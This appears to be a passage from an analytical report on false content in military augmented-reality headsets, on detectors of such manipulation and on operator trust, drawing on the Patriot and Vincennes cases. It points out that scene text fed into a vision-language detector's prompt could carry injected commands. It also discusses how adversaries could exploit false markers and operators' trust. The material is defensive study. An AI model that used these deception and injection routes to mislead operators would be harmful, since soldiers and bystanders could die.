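CAESAR is a mixed-reality game in which teams search for hostages among virtual fires, gas and armed adversaries. Zhu and colleagues built several attacks into it, including false messages about hazards and a hazard shown in the wrong place. So far they have reported results with human participants for only one kind of attack, which delays the display's response and lowers its frame rate.

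Twenty-two people aged 19 to 32 played in pairs. Each mission lasted about 25 minutes and had five virtual floors, each with a different delay. The researchers planned two missions per pair but analysed only the first, because some pairs ran out of time. Every pair met the delays in the same order.

| Floor | Added delay | Rescues timed | Mean time per rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 | 56 seconds |
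| 2 | 17 milliseconds | 15 | 62 seconds |
| 3 | 62 milliseconds | 30 | 37 seconds |
| 4 | 9 milliseconds | 21 | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 25 milliseconds | 28 | 35 seconds |

Teams rescued the most hostages at the two longest delays. Zhu and colleagues think players adapted to the lag by starting rescues earlier, and they consider it unlikely that practice alone explains the results. They point out that the differences between delays are statistically significant. But each delay always occurred on the same floor, so a significance test cannot show whether the delay caused the differences.

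Practice seems to explain these results better than delay does. Teams made their first rescue significantly sooner on the floors with delays of 9, 25 and 62 milliseconds than on the first floor, but not on the floor with a 17-millisecond delay. Trust in the system was also slightly higher at those three delays, with no significant change at 17 milliseconds. If delay had caused these changes, the effect should have been larger at 17 milliseconds than at 9. Practice would explain the pattern because the 17-millisecond floor came second and the 9-millisecond floor fourth.

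The study therefore doesn't show that delay helps or that it is harmless, because practice could have hidden a harmful effect. It also provides little evidence about labels that have to stay on real objects. If a soldier's head turns at 100 degrees per second and the labels lag by 62 milliseconds, each label is about 6 degrees out of place, or 11 metres at a distance of 100 metres. That is enough to put a threat label on the wrong person until the head stops moving.

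### What carries over to trained soldiers

Neither study provides a success rate that applies to soldiers. Wang and colleagues tested mostly inexperienced volunteers on household tasks, aligned the copied blocks with the real scene by hand, and assumed that an attacker had already compromised the application. They had no comparison group without an attack. Zhu and colleagues used a combat-like game, but they don't describe their participants as soldiers or rescuers.

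The kind of deception also differs. The volunteers had to judge whether a block or a table was physically there. A soldier who sees a red diamond over a building knows the diamond is virtual and has to judge whether the information behind it is true. The finding that 85% mistook a copied block for a real one therefore has little bearing on map symbols or threat labels. It is more relevant to night displays that show the whole scene as video.

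The detours are a better guide, because they didn't depend on mistaking a virtual object for a real one. A soldier who thinks a minefield marker is 95% likely to be false still has good reason to walk around it, since a detour takes minutes and a mine can kill. An adversary could therefore use such markers to steer a patrol towards an ambush without convincing anyone that the mines exist. This reasoning doesn't extend to shooting, because a soldier who doubts a threat label usually has good reason to wait. Neither study tested whether people would fire on a label they didn't believe.

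Trained soldiers will probably be more suspicious than study volunteers, since they expect an enemy to deceive them and can compare displays with the rest of the squad. But most strange events on a new headset will still be ordinary faults. If faults produce one odd label a day and the enemy produces one a month, a soldier who always blames a fault is right about 97% of the time. The soldier therefore has little reason to look more closely when the enemy's label appears.

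Some of Wang and colleagues' participants noticed false objects only when they deliberately searched for them, and one said that constant suspicion soon led to fatigue. Touch was more reliable than sight for telling real objects from virtual ones, but a soldier can't use touch to check a contact 300 metres away.

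## Detecting and limiting false content on augmented-reality displays

Soldiers can't stay suspicious of every mark on a headset display for hours, so researchers want the headset to do part of the checking. Some try to prove in advance that a display can't mislead its wearer in certain ways. Others build software that looks for false content or restrict what applications may draw.

### Proving a limit on the display

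Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program can never do a certain thing, whatever input it receives. In its call for proposals *Intrinsic Cognitive Security (ICS)* (2023), DARPA asked researchers to extend these methods to people wearing headsets. *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (Rushby, 2001) set a precedent by describing how to write down an operator's mental model of a machine and calculate where the machine would behave differently.

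A limit on how much of the view overlays may cover shows how such a proof works. This example is invented and isn't one of DARPA's. Let

C(t) = area covered by overlays at time t / area of the display

and require that C(t) ≤ 0.2 at all times. The headset has one program, the compositor, that merges the drawings of all applications into the final picture. If the compositor drops the least important items from any frame that would exceed 20%, engineers can prove that the limit always holds. The display starts blank, so C is zero, and the compositor never releases a frame that breaks the rule. Therefore no sequence of requests can break it, including sequences that nobody thought to test.

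A limit on how much of the view marks may cover would stop an adversary from flooding the display, but it wouldn't stop a well-placed mark. On a display 40 degrees wide and 30 degrees high, a person 100 metres away fills about 0.025% of the view. One opaque mark could hide that person and use almost none of the allowed area. A stricter rule could forbid marks that cover people, but the headset would then need a detector to find them, and the detector could miss someone even if the compositor were proven correct.

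The larger gap lies between the display and the wearer's mind. An army cares less about the area of overlays than about whether the soldier notices a threat. A guarantee about noticing has the form

system S obeys its rules, and model H describes the wearer ⇒ P(wearer notices the threat) ≥ 0.95

A mathematical proof can show that a guarantee follows from assumptions about the user (H), but only experiments can support those assumptions. If rested volunteers in daylight notice 95% of threats but tired soldiers at night notice only 80%, the guarantee is false even though the proof is valid. DARPA acknowledged part of this problem from the start, saying that some guarantees would have to be probabilities because a user may become distracted whatever the headset does.

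Some guarantees about a headset depend more on psychology than others. To prove that a headset doesn't share the wearer's pupil size unnecessarily, engineers need only a model of how data move through the software. To limit the risk of nausea, they need to know how much lag makes most people ill, but not the biology behind it. To limit distraction at key moments, they also need a model of the mission that specifies those moments.

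*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (November 2026) describes how to translate a model of human thinking into a state machine and analyse it with a model checker, a program that searches the machine's possible states. The checker can show that the simulated person always finishes a task or reaches a goal, but not that a real person would.

### What the programme has published

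DARPA planned the work in two 18-month phases, the first for proofs and models and the second for prototypes. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers pick three for cyber security protection for mixed reality systems* reports contracts from June and July 2024 worth $8.1 million for SRI, $7.7 million for Systems and Technology Research and $4.9 million for Apogee Research. Another team, VeriPro, has $9 million, according to GW Engineering's *Enhancing the Security of Mixed Reality Technologies* (2024). On that schedule, the first phase should have ended around the start of 2026 and the programme should finish in mid-2027.

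DARPA said it would measure success by the number of proved guarantees and validated models, but its programme page, DARPA's *ICS*, listed no results in January 2026. The teams have published more. Iowa State University's *MATRICS*, a page about a project led by Collins Aerospace, lists nine papers and talks from 2025 and 2026, including one called "Can Someone Prove Your Operator Won't Get Distracted?". Collins Aerospace has also published an online catalogue of attack patterns that separates symptoms from vulnerabilities, so nausea counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker could feasibly cause it.

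*Probabilistic Verification of Cybersickness in Virtual Reality Through Bayesian Networks*, by Wu, Ahmed and colleagues, comes close to the kind of guarantee DARPA asked for. Its framework verifies statements about the risk of sickness, where earlier methods only predicted its onset. It uses a Bayesian network, which links variables such as system settings and bodily responses by conditional probabilities. Researchers at four of the VeriPro universities also built CAESAR, the rescue game described earlier. Zhu and colleagues have released its code, so other teams can test their defences against the same attacks.

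Brendan David-John, who works on SRI's project, said that a formal understanding of human behaviour had hardly ever been attempted because it is "extremely difficult" (Virginia Tech, 2025). The attention study that the project helped to fund supports this view.

### A model of what people overlook

*Modeling Object Attention in Mobile AR for Intrinsic Cognitive Security* (Dirksen, Kumaran and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of a soldier watching for enemy positions through a headset. An adversary could fire a flare, fly a swarm of drones or set out dummy equipment to draw the soldier's attention away from an outpost. If software could predict that the soldier would overlook the outpost, it could remove clutter from the display or outline the outpost on it.

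Dirksen and colleagues pooled four earlier studies in which 120 people wearing a HoloLens 2 headset searched for gems, most of them virtual. Participants then said whether they had come across particular objects, such as a fire hydrant, giving 1,152 answers in total. The researchers used memory as a stand-in for attention because people rarely remember things they didn't attend to, though people also forget things they did notice.

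Their model predicted recall from three scores, which combined measured factors for the object, the scene and the user's state. It explained about a quarter of the variation (r² = 0.254). The user's state had by far the largest effect, but this mostly reflects a difference between studies. The factor with the most weight was whether participants knew that a memory test was coming. Only those in the fourth study knew, and they also had 18 objects each to remember instead of six or nine. Dirksen and colleagues confirm that the factor had no effect within any single study.

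They also report that their model had the best F₁ score in three of the four studies, counting one tie. F₁ is the F-beta score from earlier with β = 1. It is a misleading measure here, because most people in the first three studies remembered most objects. A model that always answers "remembered" and is right in a share A of cases has

F₁ = 2A / (1 + A)

In the third study, the model's reported accuracy was 0.646 and its F₁ was 0.785. If the researchers calculated both scores over all the answers together, the model didn't correctly identify any forgotten objects in that study. Under the same assumption, it correctly identified at most four in the first study. In the fourth study, where people forgot 63% of the objects, the model was right 65% of the time, only slightly better than always answering "forgotten". A warning system has to find the objects that a soldier will overlook, so this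 model isn't ready to control a display.

The raw data are more useful than the model because they show how much people vary. In the fourth study, one person remembered one object out of 18 and another remembered 14, so a guarantee that holds for the average wearer could fail badly for some members of a squad. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025) describes the same difficulty in eye-tracking models of awareness, which overfit severely because users differ and realistic data are scarce. According to GW Engineering's *Eyes on Trust*, a headset may misread eye-tracking data and attention cues when latency rises, so an attacker who slows the system may also prevent the monitoring software from tracking the wearer's attention correctly.

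### Comparing the display with the scene

Another approach looks for false content in the picture without considering the wearer's state of mind. Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, study overlays that change what a real scene means, such as a few virtual strokes that turn "Exit 3" into "Exit 8". The Duke University researchers sort these attacks by what they change (a character, a phrase or a non-verbal pattern such as an arrow) and by purpose (to replace information, hide it or add something false). Seven of the nine combinations make practical sense.

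Xiu and Gorlatova's detector, VIM-Sense, receives two pictures, one of the raw scene and one with the overlays. Text-recognition software reads the words in both. A vision-language model then describes the scene and the virtual content, considers whether that content changes the scene's meaning, and answers yes or no. Xiu and Gorlatova tested the detector on 452 pairs of short videos, 241 of them with an attack. It was right 88.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with a much smaller open model. A detector that always answered "attack" would have scored 53.3%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models would probably do better, but a soldier with a poor connection needs a model that runs on the headset or nearby.

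The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. The standard version told the model that the user isn't easily fooled, and the researchers also tested versions that removed or reversed that sentence.

| Instruction about the user | Attacks missed | Harmless overlays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Not easily fooled | 11% | 11% |
| No such statement | 12% | 19% |
| Easily fooled | 5% | 59% |

Even the best of these would raise too many false alarms for continuous use. If a headset draws 1,000 marks during a patrol and one of them is false, the standard version would flag about 114 true marks, and a flagged mark would have less than a 1% chance of being the false one. The false-alarm rate may be lower in practice, because Xiu and Gorlatova designed many of their harmless overlays to resemble attacks. But even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for each attack.

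VIM-Sense also took about seven seconds to return a result, in simulation and in 30 trials on a phone. Xiu and Gorlatova consider this acceptable for slow tasks such as indoor navigation but not for driving. If a headset holds back each mark until the check is complete, the mark for a vehicle moving at 50 km/h will appear almost 100 metres behind it. If the headset shows the mark at once, the soldier may act before the warning arrives. A reasonable compromise is to show the mark immediately in a style that means "unchecked".

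Comparing the augmented picture with the raw one can only detect overlays that conflict with something in view. It cannot detect a false symbol for a battery behind a hill, because nothing in the raw picture contradicts it, or an inflatable tank, because the tank appears in both pictures.

### CADAR

Chen, Andreyev and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality*, built a detector that doesn't need the raw view. CADAR uses the recent past as its reference and works in five steps:

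1. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, receives a video frame and a description of the task. It lists the relevant objects and their relations, such as a sign above a door, and CADAR stores them as a graph. Each object has scores for its importance to the task and for how reasonable it is in that scene.
2. CADAR matches each object to earlier frames by its name, description and appearance. An object without a close match counts as new.
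3. For a matched object, CADAR tests whether the description or appearance has changed more than it normally does.
4. Two simple rules cover the other cases. If an important object is missing from two frames in a row, CADAR reports a removal. If a new object has a low score for reasonableness, CADAR reports an addition.
5. If nothing looks wrong, a particle filter updates the object's record. It draws repeatedly from past observations, favouring those that resemble the new one, and stores their average, so that one bad answer from the language model doesn't corrupt the record.

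The test in the third step uses the squared distance

D² = (z − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − c)

where z is a list of numbers that describes the object now, c is the average of that list over frames considered clean, and Σ records how much the numbers usually vary. CADAR raises a flag when D² exceeds a value that an unaltered object should exceed only 1% of the time. That still adds up. With ten objects and two tests for each, about 18% of clean frames would contain at least one false flag if the tests were independent.

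Chen and colleagues tested CADAR on 160 attack videos, each about five to ten seconds long, with scenes from motorways, laboratories, building sites and hospitals. They compared it with two general models that can interpret video and with two video classifiers they had trained.

| System | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| CADAR | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 69.4% |
| 3D ResNet (trained classifier) | 42.4% |
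| ViViT (trained classifier) | 41.1% |
| GPT-o3 | 39.2% |

The researchers scored CADAR on each frame but the other systems on each video, so the results aren't directly comparable. If an attack begins halfway through a video, a system that never raises an alarm is right about half of the frames but wrong about the video. CADAR's lead of 10.7 points could therefore come partly from the scoring. Gemini 2.5 did better than CADAR on added objects, at 90.5% against 82.1%, despite the stricter test. The researchers used the 40 videos without attacks only for the trained classifiers, so the results include no false-alarm rate for whole videos. Chen and colleagues also don't report how long CADAR takes.

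CADAR's main weakness is that it depends on a clean history. It detected about 80% of altered texts with 11 reference frames, but only about 55% with three. False content already present when the headset starts would become part of the reference, and an adversary who changed a label gradually might stay within its normal variation. The removal rule also has a problem, because an important sign disappears from view whenever the soldier turns away.

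Unlike a model that only answers yes or no, CADAR can point to the object that changed and the measurement that triggered the flag, although it located the attack correctly in only 68% of cases. A soldier could check one named sign much faster than a general warning that something is wrong.

Both detectors depend on vision-language models, which an adversary can also deceive. VIM-Sense inserts text from the scene into the model's instructions, so a written command like those described earlier could reach the detector as well as the system it protects. None of the seven attack types in the Duke data targets the detector. If the headset uses the same model to label the scene and to check the labels, the same deception may defeat both functions.

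### Simpler controls

A headset can enforce rules about which applications may draw which content without using a language model, so it can apply them before a frame appears. For example, the compositor could let only the tactical application draw threat symbols, or prevent any application from covering a teammate's position. Arya, a system that Kiron Lebeck and colleagues presented in 2017, identifies important real objects and alters virtual content that would block them. Xiu and Gorlatova point out that this approach doesn't catch an overlay that changes an object's meaning without hiding it.

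Restrictions on applications are suited to the attackers that researchers usually assume. In CAESAR, the attacker controls an application or a server but can't break the operating system. Zhu and colleagues changed the brightness of the wearer's surroundings through controls that the headset's maker offers to ordinary applications. A military headset could withhold those controls. But no drawing rule stops the tactical application from displaying a false track that it received over the network.

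The wearer needs to know where a mark on the display came from. A label could show that a symbol is based on one drone's report from four minutes ago, and signed sensor data could make that claim hard to forge. The compositor has to draw the label, because a malicious application would otherwise label its own content as trustworthy. Provenance can also help after an incident. *Principled and Automated Approach for Investigating AR/VR Attacks* (2025) presents RealityCheck, an auditing system that traces an attack's cause and effects, but it serves investigators, not the wearer.

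Labels on virtual content should help most when the wearer would otherwise mistake it for part of the real scene. Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, had three people drive a toy car through a model town in which overlays had changed the names on buildings. Two didn't notice the changes and drove to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. Three people are very little evidence, but those two lacked the information that a mark identifying the word "hotel" as virtual would have provided.

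In the study by Wang and colleagues, 20 of 26 people walked around obstacles they already knew were virtual. The same mark would have done little for them, because what they lacked was a reason to ignore the obstacles. A label that names an untrusted source might give them one, but the study didn't test this. Even that may not be enough when the wearer loses little by obeying a false mark, as with the minefield marker described earlier.

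Wang and colleagues also call for safeguards at moments of physical interaction. In a military headset, this could mean a confirmation step before a soldier passes a target to the artillery. The step would be more useful if it removed the overlays and showed the source and age of the target report, because a soldier asked only "Are you sure?" would answer from the same false display. Confirmation steps can't cover every consequential action, since a patrol can change its route without giving the headset any input.

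A switch that instantly hides all overlays would let soldiers compare the views with and without them, as VIM-Sense does, in well under seven seconds. Some indirect evidence suggests this would work. When the Duke researchers showed 26 people the raw and altered videos together, the participants' answers agreed strongly with the correct labels, averaging 4.53 out of 5. But the participants knew about the attacks and were looking for them. The switch would also have to bypass the software it is meant to check. That is easy with see-through glasses but not with digital night vision, where the video under the overlays may be false and removing the headset leaves the soldier unable to see in the dark.

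A switch that hides the overlays should work only while the soldier holds it down. DARPA counts an attack as successful if it overwhelms users until they turn off their equipment, and a soldier who permanently hides the overlays also loses the true positions of friendly troops.

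## When operators trust too much or too little

A warning label or a switch on a headset only helps if the soldier has calibrated trust in the display, which means relying on it about as much as its reliability in the present conditions justifies. A detector may correctly identify 95% of vehicles on an open road but only 60% at the edge of a wood full of decoys. An operator who trusts it equally in both places trusts it too much or too little in at least one of them.

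Suppose an operator and a detector each judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Both kinds are equally common, and the two make their errors independently. If the detector is right with probability m and the operator with probability h, then when they disagree the chance that the detector is right is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

With m = 0.9 and h = 0.8, this probability is 69%, and the operator should defer to the detector. If deception lowers m to 0.6, the probability falls to 27%, and the operator should overrule the detector. The screen may look the same in both cases, so the operator needs another way to know that conditions have changed.

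Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much, accepting its output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting errors into acting on wrong output and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Deceivers use decoys to cause the first error and adversarial patches to cause the second. Operators who trust too little reject correct output, which psychologists call algorithm aversion when the adviser is software. A deceiver can encourage this too, for example by letting the enemy discover a few dummy launchers so that its analysts dismiss the report of a real one.

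Operators are more likely to trust a system too much when it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An adversary might therefore do best to leave a new system alone until its users have stopped checking it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

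During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The errors came from software, faulty or missing equipment, training and procedures, rather than from deception by an adversary.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria for such missiles, which were very broad because they covered types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq.

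The crew checked the contact with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends an aircraft a coded signal and waits for a coded reply, but received no reply. The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the aircrew didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

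*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence by the crew and blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the training. The British account is more convincing because one failed transponder shouldn't be enough for an aircraft to be classified as a target.

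On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to the official summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded a missile track. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile, and the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

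The second report may not have been independent evidence. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars near each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, known as ghost tracks. If that happened here, the fault itself caused the batteries to agree.

Accounts of the launch itself differ. According to the official summary, the command centre ordered two missiles fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who led the service's later research on Patriot crews, writes that commanders had put the launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss so that someone would take a second look before firing. By his account, the officer in charge then ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and didn't realise that this removed the safeguard. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher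 fired.

### What carries over to deliberate deception

These cases can't show how often a deception would succeed. Patriot classified contacts by programmed criteria, unlike the trained detectors discussed earlier, and nobody was trying to fool it. The conditions were also unusual. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties but only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

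The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had one classification from the software, one check that had failed without their knowing, little contact with anyone who had better information, and about a minute to act. An adversary could try to put another crew in the same position with forged echoes and jamming. The failed check is especially worrying because an aircraft's failure to reply suggests an enemy only if the IFF equipment at both ends works.

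The US Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024. While the cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending an aircraft carrier against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, it fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship launched both missiles within about a minute. The first hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the second missed. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch didn't know that the ship's IFF wasn't working, and people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The Houthis contributed to the mistake only by attacking, since a real attack gives operators good reason to expect more threats.

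### After the machine has been wrong

The second Patriot shootdown led to the opposite error. Hawley reports that the Air Force, which controlled the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order applied to every crew, including those who still judged the system correctly. Ballistic missiles often arrive before a crew can get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. An enemy who could have caused both errors deliberately would have gained far more than the loss of two aircraft.

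Pilots lost trust too. According to Ding, they feared flying in airspace that Patriots covered because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft. One F-16 pilot fired at a battery after its radar locked on to the plane. Some Patriot crews also had doubts. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who spent the war with a Patriot battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L* (2004) that crews sometimes saw tracks of incoming missiles that didn't exist. Suspecting that some tracks are false doesn't help a crew much if it can't tell which ones.

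Laboratory research suggests that people respond less to alarms after false ones. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. An operator who did this would ignore half of the true alarms once an adversary's fakes made up half of all alarms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a person.

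But operators don't always neglect alarms that are often false. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts at American air traffic control centres in 2009. About 45% of the warnings were false, yet they found no evidence that controllers at the centres with more false warnings neglected true ones or responded late. Controllers can see the aircraft's tracks for themselves, and many had acted before the warning came. This suggests that false alarms are most harmful when operators have no other information.

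To stay calibrated, an operator should also limit a loss of trust to the conditions that caused it. Suppose inflatable guns have fooled a daylight camera ten times in one valley. The operator then has good reason to doubt daylight detections of guns there, but not a radar track of a moving vehicle or the same camera's view of a bridge. A single reliability figure for the whole system would hide this difference.

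### Experiments on following advice

The largest experiment on military identification, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

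Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers in an estimated 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The result is harder to interpret than that, because changing an answer isn't necessarily an error. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 right out of five on a task with two possible answers, which is hardly better than chance. By the formula above, someone who is right 53% of the time and believes the algorithm is right 80% of the time should switch whenever the two disagree. Because the advice was random, it disagreed with participants about half the time, so they switched in at most about 46%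 of disagreements. Many of them kept an answer that was close to a guess when they had reason to think the algorithm's was better. The study is a good measure of willingness to follow advice, but weaker evidence of bias.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public. In the easier rounds where an AI gave wrong advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

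The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That conclusion seems unreliable because of how the rounds were counted. Kahn and colleagues say they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 almost exactly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The AI should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those. The 45% therefore probably includes many rounds in which correct advice confirmed a correct answer, so there was nothing to reject.

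*Black Box Warfare*, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, also found strong evidence of aversion, despite the common fear that soldiers will defer to AI targeting aids. In the study, 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real one, and the aversion was especially evident when a strike risked high collateral damage. People may be more willing to overrule a machine when a mistake would kill bystanders. This is reassuring about false targets, but an adversary who hides real launchers among civilians could exploit the same caution.

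None of these experiments included a deceiver who adapts to what operators do. They show how people treat advice that is sometimes wrong, but in combat the enemy would choose when the advice is wrong.

### How well the usual remedies work

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, since the cadets responded to evidence of reliability. But in this experiment, advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others, so the description made the cadets more trusting for no benefit. A high confidence score on a well-made decoy could have the same effect on an operator.

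**Explanations.** In the Israeli study, features that explained the AI's reasoning reduced aversion to it, which helps when the system is right. But when it has mistaken a decoy for a real target, an accurate explanation might list a barrel, two wheels and a camouflage net, all of which are in the picture. An army needs to know whether explanations help people reject false targets as well as accept true ones. Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that designs work best when they prompt users to verify the output independently, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

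**Training.** Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point result suggests training could reduce automation bias, but noted that cadets' training is probably not typical of the military. The comparison can't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets volunteered, West Point selects its students, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Background in AI also didn't predict who followed wrong advice, so lessons about AI are less likely to explain the gap.

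After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers this an important change but reports that the same kinds of incident still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Crews also moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have prevented many of the shootdowns, because they had too little time and information to overrule the software.

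Many armed forces promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person will approve each attack. If a system labels 100 contacts as targets and 20 of the labels are false, how much this approval adds depends on whether the person can see enough to identify those 20.

| Reviewer | True targets approved | False targets approved | False share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 | 20 | 20% |
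| Sees only the labels and rejects 30% | 56 | 14 | 20% |
| Sees the pictures and rejects 80% of false targets and 10% of true ones | 72 | 4 | 5% |
| The same, but half the false targets are dummies that look real to people | 72 | 11 | 13% |

The second reviewer seems careful but has no information to tell true labels from false ones, and so rejects both at the same rate. Scores would help little, because software could reject low-scoring contacts just as well by raising its threshold. The third reviewer has separate evidence and makes different errors from the detector's. The fourth has the same evidence as the third, but that evidence is less useful against objects that fool both people and machines.

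Even a reviewer with good evidence needs time and attention. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army general described the crews' work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. So a person's presence is weak evidence that anyone has checked a contact.

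### The case for relying on the machine

Reducing automation also creates risks. In 2003, Patriot batteries fired interceptors at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and the missiles caused no coalition casualties or damage. The board recommended more operator control but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in such an attack. If a person must examine every contact, an enemy could send more contacts than people can examine.

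People also misread accurate data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion and say Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding's account of the investigation supports only the claim that the system supplied accurate data.

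The crew may not have distrusted the machine. In one reconstruction Ding describes, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. The display also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer who had served on similar ships had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. Operators had to work this out by comparing altitudes from different times, in combat, with about four minutes between the airliner's appearance and the decision to fire.

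Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) takes a similar view of design, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set once a system is in service. Some can still be improved later. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the Navy found that the ship's IFF software fault affected other ships too, and The War Zone reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. But those repairs began only after the ship had hit a friendly jet, and the sailors on watch that night could do nothing about a fault they didn't know about.

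## Checking one sensor against another

Comparing data from two sensors can reveal a fault or a deception that neither sensor shows on its own, even if the defender doesn't know what method the adversary used. But sensor fusion can combine true and false data into one estimate without testing whether the sensors agree.

### Combining is not comparing

Suppose a camera puts a truck 1,000 metres away, with a typical error of 40 metres. A radar with a typical error of 30 metres puts it at 1,250 metres, because a forged echo has added 250 metres. A standard way to fuse the two gives the more precise sensor more weight:

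fused range = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ are their typical errors (standard deviations). The fused range is 1,160 metres, where there is no truck. The formula gives it a typical error of only 24 metres, less than that of either sensor. The formula assumes that all errors are ordinary measurement errors, so a false input makes the estimate wrong without making it look uncertain.

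A consistency check uses the same numbers to measure disagreement:

disagreement = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

This comes to 250 / 50, or 5. Random errors alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million measurements, so the software should raise an alarm. The alarm doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out deception either, because some disagreement is normal. If the alarm limit is 3 and we ignore random error, an adversary can add almost 150 metres to the radar range without setting off the alarm, shifting the fused estimate by up to 96 metres.

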